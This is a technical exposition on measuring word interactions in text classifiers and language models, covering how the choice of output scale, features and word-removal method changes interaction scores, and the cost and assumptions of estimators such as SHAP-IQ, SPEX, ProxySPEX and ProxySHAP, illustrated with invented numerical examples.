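An interaction score depends on which output the analyst measures, because effects that add up on one scale usually don't on another. Suppose two words each add 2 to a classifier's logit, which is 0 without them. The logits for neither word, each word alone and both together are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the mixed difference is zero. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.982, and their mixed difference is 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.5 = −0.28. It is negative because either word alone raises the probability to 0.881, so the other can add at most 0.119.

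Because a probability can't exceed 1, the mixed difference in probability for these two words can't exceed 1 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.5 = −0.26, however large their interaction is in logits. If the pair raised the logit to 100 instead of 4, the interaction would be 96 in logits and still negative in probabilities.

In log-probabilities, the usual scale for generated text, the mixed difference is −0.46 for both the positive and the negative label, so an analyst could truthfully report a negative interaction for either one. This can't happen with probabilities or logits when there are only two labels, because any rise for one label is an equal fall for the other.

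Economists met the same problem in logit and probit regressions, which pass a weighted sum of variables through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Norton, Wang and Ai wrote in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* that most applied researchers misread the coefficient of the product term as the interaction effect on the probability. For two on/off variables, that effect is the mixed difference of four probabilities, which can be nonzero when the coefficient is zero. Ai and Norton (2003) warned in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* that the effect and the coefficient can also have opposite signs. They reviewed 13 economics journals and found 72 articles with such terms, none of which, in their judgement, interpreted the coefficient correctly. The coefficient in a logit model does correctly measure the interaction in log-odds, so their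 criticism applies only if readers want the interaction in probability.

### Removable and crossover interactions

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the output scale makes the effects additive. The relevant transformations are monotone, meaning they keep all outputs in the same order. Converting logits to probabilities is one example.

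In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) explained to memory researchers that the interactions that remain under every monotone transformation are crossover interactions, where the effect of one factor changes direction depending on the other. "Not" and "bad" in the invented phrase interact this way, since "bad" lowers the output without "not" and raises it with "not". The mixed difference is the effect of "bad" with "not" minus its effect without "not". This is a positive number minus a negative one, so it is positive on any scale that preserves the order of the outputs.

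| Pair and context (invented example) | Logits: neither, first, second, both | Mixed difference, logits | Mixed difference, probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not + bad, without "very" | 0, −1, −2, 1 | 4 | 0.843 |
| not + bad, with "very" | 0, −1, −3, 0.6 | 4.6 | 0.829 |
| very + bad, without "not" | 0, 0, −2, −3 | −1 | −0.072 |
| very + bad, with "not" | −1, −1, 1, 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.085 |
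| not + very, without "bad" | 0, −1, 0, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| not + very, with "bad" | −2, 1, −3, 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.014 |

The last row shows a removable interaction. When "bad" is present, "not" always raises the output and "very" always lowers it, so there is no crossover, but the mixed difference changes sign between the two scales. The Shapley interaction of "not" and "very" therefore goes from 0.3 to −0.007. "Very" also strengthens the interaction between "not" and "bad" on the first scale (from 4 to 4.6) but slightly weakens it on the second (from 0.843 to 0.829).

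The interaction between "very" and "bad" is a borderline case. It is negative on every monotone scale, but only because "very" has exactly no effect without "bad". If "very" alone lowered the logit by even 0.1, some transformation could remove the interaction on an otherwise empty text. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) puts such cases in their own category because exact equality is hard to establish from data. It classifies 66 significant interactions from one year of a journal on ageing and finds that only four are clear crossovers and most of the others are borderline.

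Loftus worried that psychologists measure the probability of recall but want to know about the information stored in memory, and they rarely know how one depends on the other. Loftus accepted that this problem disappears when the exact function is known, as it is for a classifier's logits and probabilities. An analyst can compute the mixed difference in both logits and probabilities from the same four runs, but still has to decide which one answers the question.

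Counting only crossovers as interactions would be too strict. Negation often produces a crossover, but intensifiers and redundant words usually don't, and it is still useful to know how a classifier handles them. Berrington de González and Cox make a similar point about medicine, where crossovers are rare and counting only them would miss important findings.

One of their examples shows how the purpose of an analysis can determine which scale to use. Compared with people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, the risk of lung cancer was 21.7 times as high with smoking alone, 10.2 times with asbestos alone, and 43.1 times with both. Adding the two increases in risk predicts 30.9 for both exposures, while multiplying the two ratios, which is addition on a log scale, predicts 221.3. The interaction is positive on the additive scale, though not statistically significant, and negative on the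 log scale. The researchers who collected the data wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed a special programme to stop smoking. That depends on how many cases the programme would prevent, so the additive scale was the relevant one.

### The outputs that published methods measure

HEDGE uses the probability of the predicted label, so the ceiling on probability affects its trees. It separated the adjectives in the invented review "dreadful awful film" because their interaction was −0.35. If the classifier only added the adjectives' logits, the interaction would still be 0.988 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.31. HEDGE can therefore separate two strong words that don't interact in logits.

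Archipelago avoids the ceiling. For classifiers with more than two labels, Tsang and colleagues assume the output is a class logit. In this setting, "logit" usually means the raw score a network computes for each label, not the log-odds. The probabilities depend only on the differences between these scores, so if two words together raise every label's score by 3 and neither has any effect alone, the class logit has an interaction of 3 although no probability changes. The log-odds of the label, log(p/(1 − p)), don't have this problem.

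*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a method that searches for interactions in long inputs, uses the logit of the positive class as the output for film reviews. It needs a different output for generated answers.

### Turning an answer into a number

A language model returns text, but v(S) has to be a number. The usual solution is to fix the model's original answer and measure its probability when parts of the input are missing. The model produces an answer one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the earlier tokens.

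*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) averages the logarithms of these token probabilities. Kang and colleagues use the negative log-perplexity of the original answer, which is the same average. Perplexity itself would reverse the signs, because it falls as the answer becomes more probable. Averaging also makes the scores smaller than summing would. In a 20-token answer where only the name of a city depends on the documents, every interaction is a twentieth of the size it would have with a sum.

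*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the log-odds of the whole answer. It fits a sum of scores to the model's outputs, and log-odds suit this better than probabilities because they have no upper or lower limit. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also uses them, for the same reason. Log-odds and log-probability are almost equal for a long answer with a tiny probability (−6.907 and −6.908 at a probability of 0.001), but they differ greatly for short answers that are nearly certain.

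Suppose a model answers "Lima" when asked where a film's director was born. One document names the director and another gives her birthplace. In this second invented case, all three scales give a different picture of the two documents:

| Documents kept (invented example) | Probability of "Lima" | Log-probability | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0.01 | −4.605 | −4.595 |
| either one | 0.10 | −2.303 | −2.197 |
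| both | 0.60 | −0.511 | 0.405 |
| Mixed difference | 0.41 | −0.51 | 0.20 |

Each document alone makes the answer 10 times as probable, and both together make it 60 times as probable. On a probability scale, this is a strong positive interaction, because the joint increase is far more than the sum of the separate increases. On a log scale, it is a negative interaction, because the factor would be 100 if the documents didn't interact. An analyst looking for documents that the model combines could therefore find either sign, depending on the scale.

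Scores for "Lima" also don't show what the model would answer instead. With neither document, the remaining probability of 0.99 might belong to "Madrid", to a dozen other cities or to an admission that the model doesn't know, and the value function would be 0.01 in each case. If the right documents are missing, two others might together change the answer from "Quito" to "Madrid", but their interaction would barely show in the scores for "Lima". The score can also fall when the answer stays the same, for example if the model writes "in the Peruvian capital" instead.

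Long answers are also difficult because the model receives the original answer's earlier tokens when it scores the later ones. After "She was born in Lima, the capital of", the model can predict "Peru" without any document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues let the user select one statement from an answer, and they also keep the text before it unchanged. A document that affects the statement only through an earlier sentence can therefore get a score near zero.

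Some commercial models return text without probabilities. For these, Monteiro Paes and colleagues have the model generate a new answer and measure its similarity to the original, for example by comparing embeddings or by using another model to classify whether one answer implies the other. This takes account of what the model would output instead, but the score then depends on a second model with its own scale. The answer can also change abruptly when the probabilities change gradually. Suppose the log-odds of "Lima" against its only alternative are −3 with neither document, −1 with either one alone and 1 with both, so the effects of the documents are exactly additive. A model that always gives the more probable answer outputs "Lima" only when it has both documents. If the similarity is 1 for "Lima" and 0 for the alternative, the mixed difference is 1, although it is 0 for the log-odds.

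In tests on summaries and question answering, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some of these similarity measures gave explanations close to those from log-probabilities. But their tests scored single pieces of text, and two measures that agree on those scores can still disagree on interactions.

### Tokens, words and sentences

The choice of features also changes which interactions exist. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un" and "watchable", and an invented classifier has a logit of 0 for an empty input, 0 for "un", 1 for "watchable" and −2 for both. The two pieces have an interaction of −2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −3. If the whole word is one feature, the same classifier gives it a main effect of −2, and there is no pair of features within the word to interact. Two models can therefore have different token interactions only because their tokenizers split words differently, so a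 comparison between them should use words as features.

Merging features also changes the scores of the remaining features. In "not very bad", the Shapley values are 1.2 for "not" and −0.3 each for "very" and "bad". If "very bad" is treated as one feature, its score is −0.7 instead of the −0.6 that the two words total separately, and the score of "not" rises to 1.3. The scores change because the Shapley value divides the Möbius coefficient for all three words, 0.6, equally among the features. "Very" and "bad" together receive 0.4 of it as separate features and 0.3 as a merged feature.

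The same happens with sentences, and the differences can be much larger. If a Möbius coefficient involves nine words of one sentence and one word of another, the first sentence's words receive nine tenths of it in total, but the sentence gets only half when it is treated as a single feature. A sentence's score is therefore not the sum of its words' scores. The order of an interaction also changes. An interaction between two sentences of 20 words each has order 2, but it can include word interactions of any order up to 40, and strong interactions between individual words can cancel within it.

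Kang and colleagues use words as the units for film reviews and for questions that require arithmetic on a paragraph, and sentences for questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences and say that the right size depends on the application. Someone checking an answer against its sources needs to know which sentences to read, but testing whether a classifier has learned negation requires words as units. Larger units also reduce the number of features and model runs.

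Monteiro Paes and colleagues start with large units, such as paragraphs or sentences, and divide some of them into phrases or words. This works well for finding the most influential words, but it can miss interactions if the analyst divides only high-scoring units. In the two-word text "not bad", "bad" has a Shapley value of 0 because its two effects cancel. A whole sentence can score near zero for the same reason and so be left undivided.

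The analyst can also leave some text out of the features, such as punctuation, a prompt template or stop words (very common words that text software often ignores). This text then stays in the input for every run. Many stop-word lists include "not". With "not" always present in the invented phrase, "bad" raises the logit from −1 to 1, so it looks like a positive word with a main effect of 2, and the negation doesn't appear among the interactions.

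### Choosing a scale and reporting it

Logits are better for learning how a classifier combines words. The last layer computes them by addition, and they have no upper limit that could create an interaction between words just because both favor the same class. However, a rise in probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 changes the logit as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.909, although almost no user would notice the former. Probabilities are better for questions about consequences, such as how much a pair of words adds to the chance that a filter removes a comment. Log-probabilities suit long answers because token probabilities multiply, but "no interaction" then means that the words' effects on the probability multiply too.

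A report of interaction scores should therefore name the exact output, the label or answer it refers to, the features, and any text that was always kept. For generated text, it should also say whether the score is a sum or an average over tokens, and show a few of the model's answers when parts of the input are missing. For an important pair, it helps to print the four outputs next to the score. In the invented example, "not" and "bad" have an interaction of 4 in the log-odds of the positive label, with words as features and "very" left blank. The probabilities are 0.50 with neither word, 0.27 with "not", 0.12 with "bad" and 0.73 with both. A reader can use these to see the crossover and calculate the score on any other scale.

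## What interaction scores cost to compute

One mixed difference takes four model runs, but an exact Shapley or Banzhaf interaction score needs the model's output for every subset of the text's words. A text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets. A 14-word text therefore needs 16,384 runs, which take under three minutes at 10 milliseconds each. A 30-word sentence would take about four months at that speed, and a 100-word review has about 10³⁰ subsets.

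The number of scores is a separate problem. A 100-word review has 4,950 pairs of words, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five. A computer can easily store 75 million scores, but reading them at one per second would take a person more than two years.

A method that produces more scores doesn't necessarily need more model runs. Exact Shapley values for a 100-word text are only 100 numbers, but computing them takes 2¹⁰⁰ runs, one for each subset of the words. The Möbius coefficients of all 4,950 pairs take 5,051 runs, because each pair is scored with all other words removed. ArchDetect scores each pair in two contexts and needs about twice as many runs.

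### Sampling the contexts

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley interactions from random orders of the words. For each pair of adjacent words in an order, the analyst takes the mixed difference with all the earlier words as context. In the invented phrase, the order "very", "not", "bad" gives 4.6 for "not" and "bad", and the order "not", "bad", "very" gives 4. The average over many orders approaches 4.3. Its typical error is the spread of the individual mixed differences divided by the square root of their number, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

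Most pairs are not neighbours in any given order. One order of 100 words takes about 200 runs and gives a mixed difference for only 99 of the 4,950 pairs. On average, a given pair gets one sample per 10,000 runs, and a given triple gets one per 1,650 orders.

SHAP-IQ avoids this by using every run for every score. It draws random subsets T of the text, runs the model once on each, and estimates the score of a set S as the average of

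± w(T∖S) · v(T) / P(T)

where P(T) is the probability of drawing T, and w(T∖S) is the weight that the index gives to the context left when the words of S are taken out of T. The sign is positive if T lacks an even number of the words in S. For the Banzhaf interaction of "not" and "bad", with all subsets equally likely, a run contributes 4·v(T) if T has both words or neither, and −4·v(T) if it has only one.

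The eight possible contributions average 4.3, as they should, but range from 0 to 12. After 100 runs, SHAP-IQ's typical error is about 0.4. Using the same 100 runs to compute 25 mixed differences for this one pair would give an error of about 0.06, but SHAP-IQ also scores all the other pairs from the same runs.

SHAP-IQ's error also depends on the size of the outputs. Adding 10 to every output of the invented classifier would change no interaction but would make SHAP-IQ's typical error about ten times as large. SVARM-IQ reduces this problem by sorting the sampled texts into groups, such as texts of the same length that contain the same members of the pair. It averages within each group before combining the groups, so a constant added to every output cancels.

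In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) worked out how fast the error of this kind of estimate grows with the length of the text. They assume that the analyst picks how many words to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks that many words at random. For Shapley interactions among k words, with k at least 2, the variance (the square of the typical error) is at most proportional to n^(k−1)/m, where n is the number of words in the text and m is the number of runs. For a 100-word text and a fixed number of runs, the bound is thus 100 times as large for triples as for pairs. They also give matching lower bounds, so a better proof would not remove this growth.

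Banzhaf interactions are easier to sample than Shapley interactions. Thies and colleagues show that if the analyst draws subsets in proportion to the index's weights, the variance is at most 4^k/m times the square of the largest output. Since all Banzhaf weights are equal, drawing every subset with equal probability meets this condition for all sets of words at once, and the bound does not depend on the length of the text. Shapley weights differ for each set of words, so no single sampling distribution is proportional to the weights for all sets.

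### Regression and the list of candidates

Regression estimators fit all the scores together. KernelSHAP-IQ, for example, finds Shapley interactions by weighted least squares on a sample of texts. This can be much more accurate than averaging, because a classifier normally returns the same number for the same text. If the model has no interactions above the chosen order, the fit is exact once there are enough different texts to determine the coefficients. Otherwise the higher-order interactions act like noise, and their effect shrinks as the sample grows.

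An ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as it has coefficients. For a 100-word review, that means at least 5,051 runs at order 2, counting the constant, and 166,751 at order 3. At order 3, the table of products that a standard solver builds would have about 28 billion entries and take up over 200 gigabytes. According to Thies and colleagues, an order-k fit takes m·n^(2k) operations for m runs and n words, so ten times as many words make an order-3 fit take a million times as many operations, even with the same number of runs.

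Penalizing the coefficients reduces the number of model runs needed. The lasso, a regression whose penalty sets most coefficients to zero, can find a few large coefficients with fewer runs than there are candidate coefficients. Kang and colleagues recommend using it on shorter texts to estimate Fourier coefficients. They found that it usually fits better than the regressions behind Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, which use Möbius terms. But the lasso still needs a column for every candidate set.

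All of these estimators take a list of feature sets and return a score for each, whether or not the model uses the set. Errors become a problem at high orders because there are so many sets. If the errors are roughly normal, about 43 of the 75 million scores for sets of five will be more than five standard errors from their true values. An analyst who sorts the scores by size could easily find mostly errors at the top.

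### SPEX: finding the sets without listing them

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, finds large Fourier coefficients without checking every candidate. It relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few coefficients are large. Small errors in the outputs stay small in Fourier coefficients, but an earlier algorithm based on Möbius coefficients failed in practice because it amplified them.

The method gives every word a random code of b bits. It then makes 2^b texts, one for each pattern of b bits, and keeps a word in a text if the word's code and the pattern both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. Suppose that b is 2 and the codes in the invented phrase are 10 for "not", 01 for "very" and 11 for "bad". The four texts are the empty text, "not bad", "very bad" and "not very", and the model's outputs for them are 0, 1, −3 and −1.

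A Fourier transform of these four outputs gives four numbers instead of eight coefficients. Each set of words has a code, in which a bit is 1 if an odd number of the set's words have a 1 in that position. Each of the four numbers is the sum of the coefficients of all sets with the same code. Engineers call this mixing "aliasing".

| Code (invented example) | Sets that share it | Sum of their coefficients |
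| --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | the empty set; all three words | −0.75 |
| 10 | "not"; "very" + "bad" | −0.75 |
| 01 | "very"; "not" + "bad" | 1.25 |
| 11 | "bad"; "not" + "very" | 0.25 |

The sum of 1.25 comes mostly from the set of "not" and "bad", whose coefficient is 1.075, but the sum alone doesn't show which set contributes most. To identify the set, SPEX repeats the runs with some words switched, so that each is removed where it was kept and kept where it was removed. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched words. When the analyst switches "bad", the sum goes from 1.25 to −0.9, so the main set contains "bad". Switching "not" also gives −0.9, while switching "very" gives 0.9, so the set must be "not" and "bad". For a phrase this short, the procedure uses all eight subsets and saves no model runs.

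Switching one word at a time would take 100 rounds for 100 words. SPEX instead switches groups of words chosen with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. Each small set of words produces its own pattern of sign changes, and a standard decoder recovers the set from its pattern. For n words, this takes about t·log₂n rounds, where t is the number of errors the code can correct. Other coefficients with the same code sometimes cause a wrong sign. The standard decoder still finds the set if the number of words in it plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. With t = 5, it can identify a pair despite three wrong signs, but a set of five only if every sign is right. Kang and colleagues use a refined decoder that treats signs from sums near zero as less reliable and can sometimes correct more errors.

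Two large coefficients can still share a code. SPEX therefore assigns codes C times independently, so that two sets that share a code in one assignment probably don't in another. When the decoder finds a set, the algorithm subtracts that set's coefficient everywhere else it occurs. This often leaves one large coefficient where there were two, and the decoder continues until it finds no new sets.

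The number of runs is about C·2^b·t·log₂n. With the published settings, C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, a 100-word text takes

3 · 256 · 5 · 6.64 ≈ 25,500 runs

The formula is approximate. The standard BCH code for this length has 40 switching patterns. With the unswitched texts included, the upper limit is 3·256·41 = 31,488 runs. Butler and colleagues put the figure at about 20,000. At 10 milliseconds per run, 25,500 runs take about four minutes. At one second per run, they take about seven hours if run one after another, but SPEX fixes all its texts in advance, so the analyst can run them in parallel.

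Longer texts add little to the number of runs. Going from 100 to 1,000 words raises the number of five-word sets from 75 million to 8 trillion, but the formula gives only about 38,000 runs for 1,000 words. Having more large coefficients increases the number of runs more than longer texts do, because they need longer codes and each extra bit doubles the number of runs.

### ProxySPEX: learning the outputs with trees

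ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, starts from random texts in which each word has a 50% chance of being kept. It fits a surrogate made of gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's output from the kept words, then reads the interactions from the surrogate. Each tree checks whether certain words are present and outputs a number, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Cross-validation chooses between 500 and 5,000 trees and sets their depth.

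A tree's Fourier coefficients can be computed from the leaves up. At a node that tests whether word i is present, each set S of other words has one coefficient from the branch without i and one from the branch with i. Half their sum is the node's coefficient for S, and half their difference is its coefficient for S with i added.

For the invented phrase, a tree might split on "bad" and then on "not". Its four predictions, averaged over texts with and without "very", are 0 for neither word, −1 for "not" alone, −2.5 for "bad" alone and 0.8 for both. The coefficient of "not" is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 among texts without "bad" and (−2.5 − 0.8)/2 = −1.65 among texts with it. Half the difference is 1.075, which is the correct coefficient for "not" and "bad" together.

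A tree of depth d can have up to 4^d nonzero coefficients, or 1,024 at depth 5. ProxySPEX sums the coefficients across all the trees and keeps the largest. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 were enough to preserve the fit. An optional last step re-estimates those coefficients by regression on the original outputs.

In their experiments, the number of runs was between 2 and 8 times n·log₂n.

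| Method, for a 100-word text | Model runs | Sets it has to consider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact index | about 10³⁰ | all up to the chosen order |
| Ordinary regression, order 2 | at least 5,051 | 5,050 |
| Ordinary regression, order 3 | at least 166,751 | 166,750 |
| SPEX | about 25,500 | only the sets it decodes |
| ProxySPEX | 1,300 to 5,300 | only sets on one path of a tree |

Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needed about a tenth of SPEX's runs for an equally good fit on one sentiment classifier and one image-captioning task. Total time fell by less, about a factor of 3 for the sentiment classifier and 5 for the image model, because fitting the trees also takes time. Avoiding runs saves less time when the model is small and fast. At fixed settings, the number of runs also grows faster with text length for ProxySPEX than for SPEX, so the tenfold saving may not hold for texts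 of thousands of words.

### Whether large interactions come with their parts

Boosted trees split on one word at a time, so they find an interaction easily if some of its words already help predict the output individually. ProxySPEX therefore relies on interactions being hierarchical, meaning that the smaller subsets of an important set of words are important too.

Butler and colleagues measure hierarchy with the direct subset rate. For each of the k largest Fourier coefficients, they remove one word at a time from its set and calculate the share of the resulting sets that are also among the k largest. The rate is the average of these shares. In the invented phrase, the three largest coefficients belong to the pair "not" and "bad", the empty set, and "not" alone. The pair scores one half because "not" is among the three but "bad" alone isn't. The other two score 1, so the rate is 83%. For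 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the rate was consistently above 80%.

A high rate is easier to achieve than it sounds, because the empty set always scores 1, and so does every single word if the empty set is on the list. If 80 of the 100 largest coefficients belonged to the empty set and single words, the rate would be at least 80% even if no pair had either of its words on the list. A stricter measure in the same paper is more convincing. It counts a set only if the set can be built up one word at a time with every intermediate set on the list, and nearly all of the largest coefficients met this condition.

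However, both rates apply to surrogates that SPEX had already fitted, not to the models. Butler and colleagues ran SPEX until the surrogate fit exceeded 0.9, which leaves up to a tenth of the variation unexplained. SPEX also finds small sets more easily than large ones, because its decoder tolerates more wrong signs for a pair than for a set of five. It is therefore most likely to miss a large set that has no important subsets.

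Fourier coefficients can be hierarchical even when the parts of a phrase have no meaning on their own. The AND of three words, for example, is perfectly hierarchical because all seven nonempty subsets have nonzero coefficients of equal size. Fixed phrases therefore satisfy the hierarchy assumption, which makes it more plausible for text.

### Correcting the trees

ProxySPEX computes scores for the trees, not the model, so any error in the trees remains in the scores, however precisely they are computed. In 2026, Thies and colleagues introduced ProxySHAP to correct this error. Because the Shapley interaction is linear, the model's score equals the trees' score plus the score of the difference between the model and the trees. ProxySHAP computes the first term exactly and estimates the second with SHAP-IQ's method.

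It also computes scores directly from the endpoints of the trees. Each endpoint applies to texts that contain certain words and lack certain others, and a formula gives its contribution to the score of any set of words. In the tree above, the endpoints for "not" alone, "bad" alone and both words contribute 1, 2.5 and 0.8 to the pair's score, for a total of 4.3. The work for one set grows with the number of questions in the trees, not with 4^d. On nine datasets, this was usually faster than going through Fourier coefficients, by factors from 2 to more than 10,000.

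The correction doesn't always help. The tree in the example already has the right score for "not" and "bad", so the true correction is zero, but an estimate from 100 random texts would typically be off by about 0.1. The correction also gives almost every candidate set a nonzero score, so the full list that using trees had made unnecessary is needed again. Thies and colleagues advise using the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is far above n^(k−1). In their tests on tabular data, it improved pair scores for up to about 90 features with enough runs, but made triple scores worse above 30 features even with the most runs they tested.

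Thies and colleagues compared methods on 54 datasets. ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by orders of magnitude, although KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes did better on pairs when there were about 30 features and many model runs. Little of this evidence is about long texts. The language tests used a DistilBERT sentiment classifier and compared the estimates with exact scores. The researchers computed these scores by running the model on every subset of features, and did so only for inputs of up to 25 features. Most of the larger tests explained boosted-tree models, which favours a tree-based method, as the researchers acknowledge. They also gave ProxySPEX default trees without the tuning its developers recommend, so the tests compare the two ways of reading a tree fairly but don't show how well ProxySPEX performs when tuned.

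Even methods that compute only single-word scores now use this approach. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses the fact that a word's Shapley value depends only on the Fourier coefficients of sets with an odd number of words. Those sets still include every triple, a number the paper describes as prohibitive, so it uses a surrogate to choose which ones to estimate.

### Tensor networks

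The 2ⁿ outputs form a tensor, here a table with one two-way choice per word: kept or removed. A tensor train stores it as a chain of small matrices, two for each word. Multiplying the "kept" or "removed" matrix for each word, in order, gives v(S). For 100 words and 10-by-10 matrices, the chain has about 20,000 entries instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

Hasegawa and Okada (2025), in *Interaction Tensor SHAP*, prove that a parallel algorithm can quickly compute any Shapley-Taylor score of a fixed order if the value function is given as a tensor train. They also prove that the problem is #P-hard for general tensor networks, which can connect their pieces in any pattern. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. They conclude that the difficulty comes from how the value function is represented, not from the index. That is true for the arithmetic, but a text model doesn't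 come as a tensor train. Someone first has to fit one to the model's outputs, and the theorem doesn't include the model runs needed to do that.

Heidari and Rabusseau fitted a tensor network whose structure follows a molecule's bonds. They report a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact Shapley values from as few as 50 runs, 10 to 100 times fewer than SHAP-IQ needed. The method suits molecules because atoms interact mostly through their neighbours. Text has no such ready-made graph, and they didn't test the method on it.

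The chain form needs only very small matrices for XOR and "at least three of five insults", which several other methods can't handle, because it only has to track whether the count is odd or how many insults have appeared so far. It fails when the effect of the second half of a text depends on many details of the first. Suppose that ten names occur in the first half and again in the second, and that the output changes sign for every name kept in both places. The matrices in the middle then have to distinguish all 1,024 combinations of names, and the chain is no smaller than the table it replaces. If each repetition came directly after the name, 2 by 2 matrices would be enough.

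### Texts on which the shortcuts fail

Each shortcut rests on an assumption about the model, and a suitable text can break it. The following examples are all invented.

Sparsity fails if many small interactions matter equally. For example, a model might take the 60 statements in a debate transcript as features, adding 1 for each kept pair that agrees and subtracting 1 for each that conflicts. If every statement agrees with 29 others and conflicts with 30, the 60 single statements and 1,770 pairs all have Fourier coefficients of the same size. With 8-bit codes, SPEX has 256 codes for 1,830 coefficients, or about seven coefficients per code. Nearly every coefficient shares a code with others, so decoding stalls almost immediately. Yet the model has no interactions above order 2, and an ordinary regression would get every score right from about 2,000 runs, less than a tenth of what SPEX uses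 for a text of this length.

A check for unclosed quotation marks can break hierarchy. Suppose a checker outputs 1 if a text has an odd number of quotation marks, meaning one is unclosed, and 0 otherwise. For a text with four marks, this is an XOR of four features, which is ideal for SPEX because it has a single Fourier coefficient. But knowing whether one, two or three of the marks are present doesn't help to predict the output. Splitting on a mark therefore doesn't improve a tree's predictions until the tree has already split on the other three, which is unlikely to happen by chance among 100 other features. Boosted trees also fitted poorly in a simulation by Butler and colleagues that used interactions among ten random sets of five features, with no smaller interactions.

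With eight quotation marks instead of four, limiting the order fails too. The only interaction now has order 8, so a decoder with t = 5 cannot recover it. A regression up to order 5 would predict about 0.5 for every text and give every set a score near zero, though its poor fit would at least show that something is missing.

Restricting the search to neighbouring words saves the most work. A 100-word text has only 485 pairs of words at most five positions apart, about a tenth of all its pairs. HEDGE limits its contexts in a similar way. But this search misses interactions between distant words. In the sentence "Not a single one of the critics who saw the film at its premiere in Cannes thought it was bad", "not" and "bad" are 19 positions apart, so the search would never test them as a pair and would report "bad" without the word that reverses it. The problem is greater for questions that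 draw on several documents, because the two sentences the model has to combine may be pages apart.

Random removal can also hide an interaction. Suppose a filter outputs 1 only if a 20-word legal notice is complete. All 20 words are present in only about one in a million of ProxySPEX's random texts, so 5,300 runs will almost certainly all return 0. The trees would then predict all those outputs correctly but give the notice no score, even though the filter outputs 1 for the original text. Thies and colleagues use sampling that makes every number of kept words equally likely, so the complete notice would appear in about one text in 21.

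## How the replacement for a removed word changes the score

The analyst in the invented example has so far replaced every removed word with a blank, but could also have used a padding token, a different word or nothing at all. For "not" and "bad", this choice can more than double the interaction score or turn it negative. Sarpong and Commey call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in attribution based on Shapley values.

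### Ways to remove a word

Let f be the model, x_S the kept words and r whatever fills the other positions. Jumelet and Zuidema distinguish four kinds of replacement, each with its own value function:

| Replacement | v(S) |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed (a mask or padding token, a zero vector, or one chosen word per position) | f(x_S, r) for a single r |
| Reference texts | the average of f(x_S, r), with r copied from each text in a set |
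| Independent words | the expected value of f(x_S, r), with r drawn without regard to x_S |
| Fitted words | the expected value of f(x_S, r), with r drawn from texts that contain x_S |

A removed word's embedding can be replaced with a zero vector, which is a list of zeros. The word can also be replaced with another word, drawn independently of the words that remain. Jumelet and Zuidema drew each replacement by its overall frequency, by its frequency at that position, or together with all the other replacements from a single text. Only the last method keeps the replacements consistent with each other.

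For a linear index such as the Shapley interaction, sampling the missing words jointly gives the same scores as averaging over reference texts, if both methods use the same texts. For ArchDetect, the two methods can give different scores because it squares its mixed differences.

Deleting a word closes the gap it leaves. The result often reads well ("not very bad" becomes "very bad"), but the text gets shorter and later words move to new positions. The change in length alone can create interactions. Suppose a filter outputs 1 for texts of at least ten words and 0 for shorter ones. In a ten-word text, deleting one word lowers the output to 0, and deleting a second changes nothing more. With the other eight words kept, every pair therefore has a mixed difference of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If blanks that count as words replace the removed words, the length stays the same and every pair gets zero.

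In a transformer, each position collects information from other positions through attention layers. Attention masking blocks the other positions from using information from the removed word but leaves their places in the text unchanged. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) introduced it as a way of removing words for explanations in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They compared it with the mask token, the zero vector, deletion, and filling the gaps with words predicted by BERT. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on film reviews and on a task about whether one sentence implies another.

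Attention masking and the mask token reduced accuracy the least. On film reviews, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking for RoBERTa, and the zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT. Filling the gap with words proposed by BERT was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a sign of how familiar the altered text is to the classifier, but this seems doubtful for words BERT proposes. If BERT fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "great", the text is ordinary, but a good classifier will label it positive even if the missing word was "dull".

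BERT and RoBERTa have a mask token because they are trained to fill in masked words. Language models that generate text from left to right usually have none. An analyst with access to such a model's internals can still use attention masking or a zero vector. With a commercial model that only accepts text, the analyst can only delete the word or replace it with punctuation or other words. Padding tokens are a poor substitute because training normally hides them from the model.

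Fitted words are harder to obtain without a masked model. A left-to-right model can predict a word from the text before the gap, but the word may not fit the text after it. A second model could fill the gap using the text on both sides, but the score would then depend on that model too. Hase and colleagues didn't test any left-to-right models, so their ranking may not apply to them.

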